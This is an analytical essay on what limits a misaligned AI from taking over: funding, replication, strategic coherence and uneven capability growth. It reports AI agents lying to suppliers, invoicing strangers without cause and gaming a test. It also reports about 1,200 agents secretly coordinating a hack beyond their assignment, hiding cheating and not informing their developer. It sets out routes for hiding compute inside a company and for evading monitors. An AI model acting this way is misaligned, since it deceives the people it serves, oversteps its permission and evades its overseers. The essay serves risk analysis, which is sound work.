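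One counterargument is that growth makes secrecy harder, because a thousand agents leave more traces than ten. The authorities may also find it easier to stop agents from paying for chips than from committing crimes. But agents that worked in many small, separate groups would be hard to eliminate completely, as hacker networks and insurgencies have been. Both points could hold, since the authorities might fail to find every group and still keep the whole population small.

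METR nevertheless gave this threshold less priority afterwards. It had more doubts about how much danger a surviving population of rogue agents would add than about whether one could survive. Being able to pay for computing power would not be nearly enough for a takeover, because rogue agents would have far fewer chips than the leading AI companies and would probably fall behind the AI systems those companies were using.

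By the time an AI could run a business for years while hiding from the police, it could probably do more harm by staying with its developer, where it would have better chips and might be helping to build its successors. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* accordingly treats sabotage as a major danger from AI well short of superintelligence. This argument is a strong reason not to treat replication as the main threshold, but it assumes that the AI can choose to stay. A criminal group could release a stolen or freely downloadable model, which would have no developer's machines to stay on.

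Safety policies have changed too. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by the nonprofit Palisade Research, past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tests for autonomous replication as a precursor to AI escaping human control.

Another reason to keep testing replication, according to Palisade Research, is that it combines several components. To copy itself without help, a model has to obtain chips, or the money to rent them, and then set up working copies on them, despite competition and defences against automated users. A combined test can reveal failures that separate tests miss, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro's hacking tests.

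Models have improved quickly at the copying itself. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that they had many of the necessary skills but consistently failed at complex tasks with many steps and could not reliably set up working copies. By May 2026, Palisade had models that broke into other machines and replicated there. Running a copy on a hacked machine requires no rent, so this result is more relevant to access to chips than to income. Such a copy lasts only until the machine's owner notices it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also points out that an AI acting on its own initiative faces more barriers than one that people release on purpose.

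### Profits in a simulated shop

Experiments with AI-run businesses test more directly whether AI can earn money. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, partly to find out whether they could acquire capital. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which it rarely recovered.

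In the harder version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. Suppliers overcharge or go out of business, customers demand refunds, and the run ends early if the model can't pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The leader in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, finished with $15,515 on average. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

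Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the computing cost of a simulated year of running a vending business at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. If real businesses worked like this one, a model could pay for its own computing more than a hundred times over.

Competition reduced the profits. When GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location, their final balances were 27%, 12% and 25% lower than when each ran alone. All three also lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from competitors. In a simulation, lying has no consequences unless the designers include a penalty, whereas a real supplier might stop dealing with a customer it caught lying.

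Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the paper that introduced the simulation and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as likely traps. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it came 12th. Its score may therefore reflect its expectation of traps as much as its business ability.

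### Losses in real ones

AI has done much worse at running a real shop. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money during the first phase. Anthropic reports that it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. It announced that it would end the discount codes, then brought them back within days.

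For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic says the agents still needed a lot of human help to stock the shelves and resolve problems with customers. A person also had to check every purchase. Another machine, in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, started with $1,000, and Futurism reports that it went broke after ordering items such as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

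Poor memory caused many of the problems at a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent set up the electricity, obtained permits and advertised for staff. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late to get any. A member of the team that built the agent thought it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. The café's early losses included one-off setup costs, so they exaggerate how badly it was doing.

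An AI-run shop in San Francisco had similar trouble. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Five months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop had no customers and was still losing money quickly.

Online businesses don't have to stock shelves, but they still have to find customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received a computer, a bank account and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom bought anything. Most of the agents were idle more than half the time. When one agent reached its email limits and a second provider blocked its account, it invoiced strangers for work they hadn't ordered. The researchers stopped it and cancelled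 the invoices.

In the most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started five businesses each, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising. But it sold nothing, and it turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent so much on advertising that it lost $203 per business. Only 1.7% of the clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The model that came 12th in the simulation was the only one that sold steadily to real customers, which suggests that simulated profits predict real ones poorly.

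| Business | Starting money | Time | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine (GPT-6 Astra) | $500 | One simulated year | $15,515 at the end; computing cost $810 | Andon Labs |
| Stockholm café | $21,000 | About four weeks | $5,700 in sales; over $16,000 spent | Landymore |
| San Francisco shop | $100,000 | Five months | Still losing money | KTVU and Slashdot |
| Seven online businesses | $300 each | 72 hours | No revenue from customers; $360 spent, plus about $2,800 on computing | Bottleneck Labs |
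| Fifteen online businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 in sales; $2,742 lost before computing costs | Faisal |

Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the two online tests can't show that these models would fail over a year. An agent might also earn more by selling software than by running a shop, since models are much better at programming than at ordering bread. And the 15 businesses had to follow rules that a misaligned AI might ignore, including a ban on contacting strangers to offer services. But Bottleneck Labs' agents had no such ban, and their unwanted emails earned nothing.

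### From one profit to a steady income

Even real profits would have to be large and steady to pay for computing power. GPT-6 Sol's total simulated profit of $13,928 would cover 12 days' rental of one eight-chip server at Amazon's price.

Competition makes it harder for an AI in hiding to earn a steady income honestly. If a model can do a job profitably, ordinary companies can rent the same model and offer the same service. Prices then fall towards the cost of the computing, and the hidden AI has extra costs that those companies don't, such as intermediaries and spare accounts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an opposing effect. Among many differing copies, those that earn money more efficiently and avoid detection better would replace the rest. This helps only if the population survives long enough for that to happen.

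Banks and other providers can also close accounts. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that someone shuts down the AI's only source of income. The chance that this income lasts a year is then 0.8¹², or about 7%. With savings, the AI could pay the rent while it opened new accounts. None of the shop experiments shows how well a model would manage this, because people supplied the bank accounts and were legally responsible for the businesses.

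An AI might not need a steady income if it could get one very large sum. With $10 million, it could run the eight servers from the earlier example for about three years. Evidence about small shops is a poor guide to whether an AI could get that much money at once.

Funding is therefore currently a plausible bottleneck for an AI running outside its developer's systems. No published experiment has shown a model earning enough in the real world to pay for its own chips, let alone doing so for months while others tried to stop it.

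### When the developer pays

On the inside route, a company no longer controls its AI but thinks the AI is working for it, so it keeps supplying chips, paying for electricity, replacing broken machines and raising money from investors. The AI doesn't have to earn money or open accounts, but it does have to hide what it does with part of the company's computing power.

On this route, METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might seek extra computing power because developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. An agent could therefore start taking chips to finish a difficult assignment, without any plan to take over.

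A few copies of an AI may be easy to hide among thousands of legitimate ones, but the use of a tenth of a company's chips should be much harder to hide, since other teams would be waiting for them. This protection weakens if the company lets AI systems allocate the chips and check who is using them. Money could also make people slower to act, because a company that earned most of its revenue from a model would have a reason to explain away signs that it had lost control of the model.

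The bottleneck depends on which route the AI takes, as an example with invented probabilities shows. If the AI operates outside the company, it has a 0.2 chance of securing a steady income and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of obtaining enough chips. If it stays inside, it has a 0.5 chance of hiding its use of the company's chips. Both routes also require strategic coherence, which the AI has a 0.4 chance of having. The last column assumes that the AI can succeed by either route and that getting resources on one is independent of getting them on the other.

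| Change | Outside only | Inside only | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Steady income certain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Access to outside chips certain | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hiding inside certain | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coherence certain | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Income is the bottleneck if the AI can only work outside, but it makes no difference if the AI works inside. Coherence matters most when both routes are open, because both depend on it.

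Better monitoring could make income the bottleneck again. If companies reduced the AI's chance of hiding from 0.5 to 0.05, its total chance by either route would fall to 0.058. Making income certain would then raise that total to 0.21, while making coherence certain would raise it only to 0.145. So anyone who expects a lack of money to hold back a rogue AI is also assuming that companies can tell what their own chips are doing.

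The example treats income and coherence as separate, but the café's repeated orders and the office shop's abandoned plan to end discounts were failures to remember and follow through. A model that got better at remembering and following through would probably also earn more.

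## Is strategic coherence the bottleneck?

Remembering past orders and sticking to a decision are only part of what a long plan takes. Strategic coherence involves at least four abilities:

- finishing long tasks, which includes noticing and repairing one's own mistakes
- judging what matters, such as which of several projects to pursue and when to give one up
- anticipating opponents, who hide what they know and change their behaviour in response
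- coordinating copies, so that a thousand of them advance one plan without getting in each other's way

An AI that had to outmanoeuvre human resistance for months would probably need all four abilities. Models have improved much faster at some than at others, so the claim that coherence is the bottleneck may be true of one ability and out of date for another.

### The arithmetic of long plans

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large one over a long plan. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the plan. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

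0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. An error then ruins the plan at only one step in 1,000, and the chance rises to

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

More generally, if e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the AI repairs, and n is the number of steps, then

chance of completing the plan = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e still at 1%, the results for longer plans are:

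| Steps in the plan | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

If an AI leaves a tenth as many errors unrepaired per step, it can carry out a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success. An AI could therefore carry out much longer plans just by checking and correcting its work, even if it got no better at the individual steps.

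Some errors in a takeover, however, can't be fixed the way a crashed program can be rerun. For example, an AI can't make a suspicious official forget a message. If one error in ten were of this kind, the AI could repair at most 90% of its errors, so the 90% column would show its best possible results. It would fail at a 1,000-step plan almost two times in three, unless it made fewer errors or found a plan with fewer steps that could expose it.

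### Weak judgement

The best evidence that coherence is holding AI back comes from METR's study of the agents that four AI companies were using internally in early 2026. Besides looking at test scores and the companies' own information, METR set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR concluded that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or searching for security flaws. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries.

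This helps explain why METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running once the company prioritized shutting it down. Starting a deployment is mostly engineering, but keeping it going requires predicting where investigators will look. METR expected robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding applies to early 2026 and may not hold at the end of the year.

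One of METR's experiments shows why opponents make planning much harder. A researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. The most advanced models at the time relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and companies could read it. A model as cunning as the researcher would therefore probably have revealed its plan while working it out. This protection lasts only as long as models need to write their plans down and someone reads them.

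The research group Epoch AI tests models' judgement on office tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In February a researcher there tried to automate his own job, and the models failed every task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that by October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

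*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, which covered six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

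That last weakness is especially relevant to takeover, because having many copies makes up for mediocre planning only if the AI can recognise the best plan the copies produce. A model that favours its own work over better work would often pick the wrong plan.

The scores are less reassuring than the verdict. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to. And an AI that falls short of an employer's standard could still be dangerous, since it might only need to be right about a few important matters.

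### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A misaligned AI can carry out a long plan only if it keeps wanting the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually put each question to the same model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

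error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the total that comes from scatter is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always chooses the same wrong option scores 0. One whose errors are all scatter scores 1.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software bugs and responded to questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent.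 When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

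Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, incoherence could prevent a misaligned AI from taking over, even one that is brilliant at individual tasks.

The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it gives the share of error due to scatter, not the amount. If a model's total error fell from 40 to 10 (invented numbers) and the part due to scatter fell from 10 to 6, error-incoherence would rise from 25% to 60%, even though the model had become more accurate and less erratic. For a long plan, the amount of error matters, not the share. The models also date from 2025, and all the tasks were far shorter than a takeover would be.

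Hägele and colleagues found a partial remedy too. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers left about a thirty-second of it. They note that this is usually impractical for actions in the world, which an AI can't undo and try again. But an AI could deliberate many times before acting once. Averaging didn't reduce bias, so if every copy of an AI misjudged what an investigator would notice, the copies would all agree on the same bad plan.

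### Longer tasks

Models' ability to finish long tasks is improving much faster than these results might suggest. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills each step required. METR tracks progress on long tasks with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

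Six months of full-time work by one person is about 1,000 hours, or 37 times the present horizon. Reaching that would take slightly more than five doublings, or about 19 months at the current rate, which is around the middle of 2028. Models would still fail at tasks of this length half the time. If errors occur randomly at a constant rate, as in the formula for long plans, reaching a 90% success rate would take about ten more months.

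METR's own results show that errors aren't that random. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plan made up entirely of tasks from the first group could continue much longer than the formula predicts. But a single task from the second group would stop the plan, no matter how many copies of the agent tried it.

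The trend itself looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present rate of doubling, an error of that size would move the date when the horizon reaches 1,000 hours by only about four months.

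Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress less impressive but has little effect on the recent trend, which is well past 30 minutes.

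The horizon's omissions are a more serious problem for a forecast of takeover. METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can act on its own. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Each of METR's tasks also comes with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while a plan for gaining power has neither and faces opponents trying to make it fail.

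### Twelve hundred agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of AI agents coordinating without permission. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard hacking test. OpenAI later investigated, as did a team from METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

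The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed what it had gathered to a newer agent with more, which then assigned jobs to others. The group also developed rules for managing itself. When one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. Some agents ran experiments that would spoil their own chances on the test, because the results might help the rest.

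Most of the agents seem to have understood what they were doing. Axios reports that they often recognized that hacking real companies was outside their assignment, and that most carried on. A handful considered telling OpenAI about the group, but none did.

Holden Karnofsky could offer only a general reason to expect AIs with slightly different goals to cooperate. The incident shows that hundreds of very similar agents can start cooperating within days, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. The handover to a successor is probably as important as the number of agents, because it lets a plan outlast the agent that began it. No single copy has to stay on course for a year if each copy can leave its successor good enough notes.

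However, the agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. They all faced the same kind of test and the same automated scorer, so whatever one learned about beating the scorer was useful to the others. Copies doing unrelated jobs in different companies would not share a problem like this. They would have to agree on some longer-term aim and trust one another to pursue it. That may be less difficult than it sounds, since the agents that gave up their own chances went beyond self-interest. But they did so for a project that would be over in days.

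The group's aim was to beat a test. It hid its cheating mainly to fool the scorer, although the same tricks affected records that people would read. The published findings don't describe a plan to keep operating after the test or to gain lasting control of anything. In May, METR had reported that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks, but that it knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The July attack was far larger than the cases METR had in mind, but it had the same kind of motive. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, still considers it a major warning.

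The outside team found no long-term plan, but it examined only a narrow slice of the episode, which weakens this evidence. Because there was so much material, the team relied on AI agents to read it, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

The attack also counts against the idea that AI failures will mostly be accidents, because hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted objective for days with little sign of randomness. Hägele and colleagues had allowed for this, worrying that when developers specify a training objective poorly, consistent pursuit of that objective could come to dominate a capable model's errors. A high score on a test is an objective of this kind.

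### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

Better strategic ability would matter less if nobody could plan very far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take over it by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They think greater intelligence gives less of an advantage over longer planning horizons, because real events become too unpredictable. For example, a sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but has little advantage for a particular day several months from now.

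Barak and Edelman also looked at the heads of large companies, who do long-range planning for a living and tend to score above average, but not exceptionally so, on tests of cognitive ability. They therefore expected that people with AI tools for short-term tasks could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals.

The evidence about company heads only weakly supports a claim about AI. Boards choose leaders for their contacts, confidence and experience as well as their intelligence. Those leaders also differ from one another much less than a future AI might differ from a person. For example, an AI might be able to read every document in a company or hold a thousand conversations at once, which no chief executive can do.

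A more important reply is that an AI might not need to see far ahead. A small advantage in many short contests can add up to a large one, as a standard problem in probability shows. Two players stake one unit in each round and go on until one of them has everything. If the AI wins each round with probability p, starts with a units and there are N units in total, then

chance that the AI ends up with everything = (1 − (q/p)ᵃ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ), where q = 1 − p

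An AI and its opponent start with 10 units each, and the loser of each round gives the winner one unit. If the AI has a 55% chance of winning each round, it ends up with everything 88% of the time, even though it never plans beyond the next round. If it starts with one unit against 99, its chance of ending up with everything is still 18%, compared with 1% if both sides were equally likely to win each round.

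Once human opponents realized what was going on, they could switch off the servers and end all the contests at once, instead of competing for one unit at a time. So the AI's small advantages add up only while people see the contests as unrelated or can't agree on what to do about them. The AI needs little foresight about the world in general, but it has to be very good at predicting what will make its opponents take notice.

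Barak and Edelman's proposed defence also depends on the loyalty of the short-term tools. If the company's assistants and the AI they are meant to guard against come from the same developer, or are copies of the same model, they might side with each other. The 1,200 agents are a discouraging example because each had a short-term task, yet none reported the others. Tools that only make predictions or check software would be safer in this respect than agents that can communicate with one another.

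Barak and Edelman are probably right that no AI will be able to foresee a whole takeover from the beginning. But the same unpredictability also limits the people opposing the AI, so it needs less foresight. Their argument is more convincing against scenarios in which a scheme unfolds exactly as planned than against those in which a hard-to-notice AI takes opportunities as they come.

### From checkable tasks to contested plans

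Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily verify an answer and reward the model for getting it right. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

A plan that lasts for months gives a developer much slower feedback than a short task does. An hour-long programming exercise can be completed thousands of times before one six-month plan produces a result. Running many plans at once would give the developer more results, but not sooner, and it would still be hard to tell which of the thousands of decisions in a successful plan were good. Simulations are faster, but the AI-run businesses that prospered in simulation and lost money in reality show how much a simulation can leave out.

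METR included some tasks that call for judgement in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR researchers who scored these tests considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks measure research judgement rather than strategy, but a strategist also has to tell a good idea from one that merely looks good. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

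Data from inside AI companies also point to a large gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own agents. He used the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. He put the best benchmark-based estimate in September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

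Using an 80% success rate makes the contrast starker. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff hand to an agent may be impossible for it, perhaps because it lacks access to a file or the instructions are too vague. If 15% of tasks were impossible whatever their length, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives a more favourable picture for longer tasks, estimating that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

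If ability on real work grew as fast as ability on METR's tasks but started 33 times lower, it would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These findings support a delay more than a permanent barrier, but none of those fields involves an opponent trying to stop the work.

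Opponents probably make the delay longer. An agent can try ten ways to fix a software bug and the bug stays the same, but a security team that catches one attempt changes its passwords, searches for other attempts and becomes harder to fool. The AI therefore faces a different problem each time and may get very few tries. Agents could practise against other AI agents, as chess programs practise against themselves, but what they learned would be useful only if real investigators and officials behaved similarly. No published test measures whether a model can keep a plan going for months against opponents.

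The abilities that look weakest at the end of 2026 are therefore judging what matters and anticipating opponents. An AI that ran its own servers and recruited its own helpers would need both, since it would have to choose its aims and avoid the police for as long as it operated. An AI inside a company might need less judgement, because the company already has a long-term plan. If managers intend to hand more of their work to AI every quarter, the AI can gain influence by doing its assigned jobs well. It would still have to avoid being caught, so on this route its coherence depends mostly on how well it predicts the people and software checking its work.

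## How does the bottleneck move when capabilities grow unevenly?

Researchers call AI's uneven abilities jagged, a term that Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces to a study Ethan Mollick co-wrote. Judging what matters and anticipating opponents may be AI's weakest abilities today, but another ability needed for a takeover could take longer to develop, because AI improves at different speeds in different fields. A forecast of when a takeover becomes possible therefore has to account for how fast each ability is improving as well as how far it falls short today.

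### Readiness dates

Suppose a component has a gap of g today, and the AI's level at it doubles every d months. The component will be ready after

d × log₂(g) months

where log₂(g) is the number of doublings that close the gap. A gap of 8, for instance, takes three. A route is ready when its last component is ready, and the scenario becomes possible when its first route is ready.

In an example with invented numbers, an AI already has enough computing power but still needs strategic coherence, funding, and either robots or recruited people to do physical work.

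| Component | Gap today | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Ready at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic coherence | 16 | 4 | 4 months | 16 |
| Funding | 4 | 2 | 6 months | 12 |
| Recruiting people | 8 | 3 | 8 months | 24 |
| Robots | 8 | 3 | 18 months | 54 |

The recruitment route is ready at month 24 and the robot route at month 54, so the scenario becomes possible at month 24. Coherence has the largest gap today, but recruitment determines the date. Robots take the longest but don't delay the scenario, because the AI can do without them. The AI could start at month 24, and carrying out the plan would take more time.

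Giving each component one free doubling in turn shows which one is the bottleneck. A doubling in recruiting brings the scenario forward from month 24 to month 16, while a doubling in any other component doesn't change the date. A second doubling in recruiting wouldn't bring it forward any further, because coherence isn't ready until month 16.

The weakest link, meanwhile, changes as time passes:

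| Month | Coherence gap | Funding gap | Recruiting gap | Robot gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 16 | ready | ready | 2 | 4.3 |
| 24 | ready | ready | ready | 3.2 |

Coherence has the largest gap until about month 5, and robots have the largest after that. An evaluator who measured all four gaps today and again at month 8 would name coherence as the weakest link the first time and robots the second, even though recruitment was the bottleneck throughout.

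Changing one growth rate can change the answer:

| Change | Recruitment route ready | Robot route ready | Scenario possible | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54 | 24 | Recruiting |
| Recruiting doubles every 5 months | 16 | 54 | 16 | Coherence |
| Recruiting doubles every 20 months | 60 | 54 | 54 | Robots |
| Coherence doubles every 8 months | 32 | 54 | 32 | Coherence |
| Robots double every 9 months | 24 | 27 | 24 | Recruiting |
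| Robots double every 6 months | 24 | 18 | 18 | Robots |

Recruiting sets the date as long as its doubling time is between about 5.3 and 18 months, so the conclusion holds even if that doubling time is quite uncertain. The conclusion is more sensitive to coherence, which sets the date instead if its doubling time exceeds six months. METR's time horizons on checkable tasks have been doubling faster than that, but the ability to carry out a plan against opponents may be growing more slowly. Robots could improve twice as fast as in the example without changing the date.

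If a component's true gap is twice the estimate, the component arrives one doubling time later than predicted, which is 4 months for coherence and 18 months for robots. A rough estimate of the gap is therefore good enough for a component that improves quickly, but for a slow one an error in the gap can move the predicted date by years. If instead the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait doubles.

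### Slow links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study a similar problem in economics with real data. They model production as a set of tasks, all of them necessary, that either people or machines can do. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing too little of another.

They found that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks. Improving them at the tasks they already did soon stopped helping much, because the work people still did by hand limited output.

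The 87% figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If automation actually proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Separately, an elasticity of 0.1 would lower the 87% to 57%. Simpler evidence that doesn't depend on ChatGPT suggests that computers can't easily do the work of everything else. The share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers were easy to substitute for other things, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on them.

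Jones and Tonetti also work out how much richer the economy would be if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Cognitive work is a third of GDP, and with σ = 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by 19%. Even infinite productivity at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. If machines also took over the last 5%, the limit would disappear.

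An AI with 95% of what a takeover route requires may gain nothing, whereas an economy that has automated 95% of its tasks is much richer than before.

In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, automation continues much as it has in the past, and average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. They ran three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, approach that point without reaching it, or never do the last 3%. The first leads to explosive growth and the last to near stagnation, but the three are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Similarly, years of steady progress on an AI's other abilities might reveal very little about whether it will ever gain the one it still lacks.

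Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the past is a poor guide here, mainly because general-purpose robots would remove many weak links together. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, based on a prediction that robots will do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so the data can't rule this out. But the forecast assumes that physical tasks will follow the trend of cognitive ones, an assumption Cotra and Lee disagreed about.

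Even such robots wouldn't remove every limit. AI won't create more land or natural resources, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out, and organisations and politics may be slow to change.

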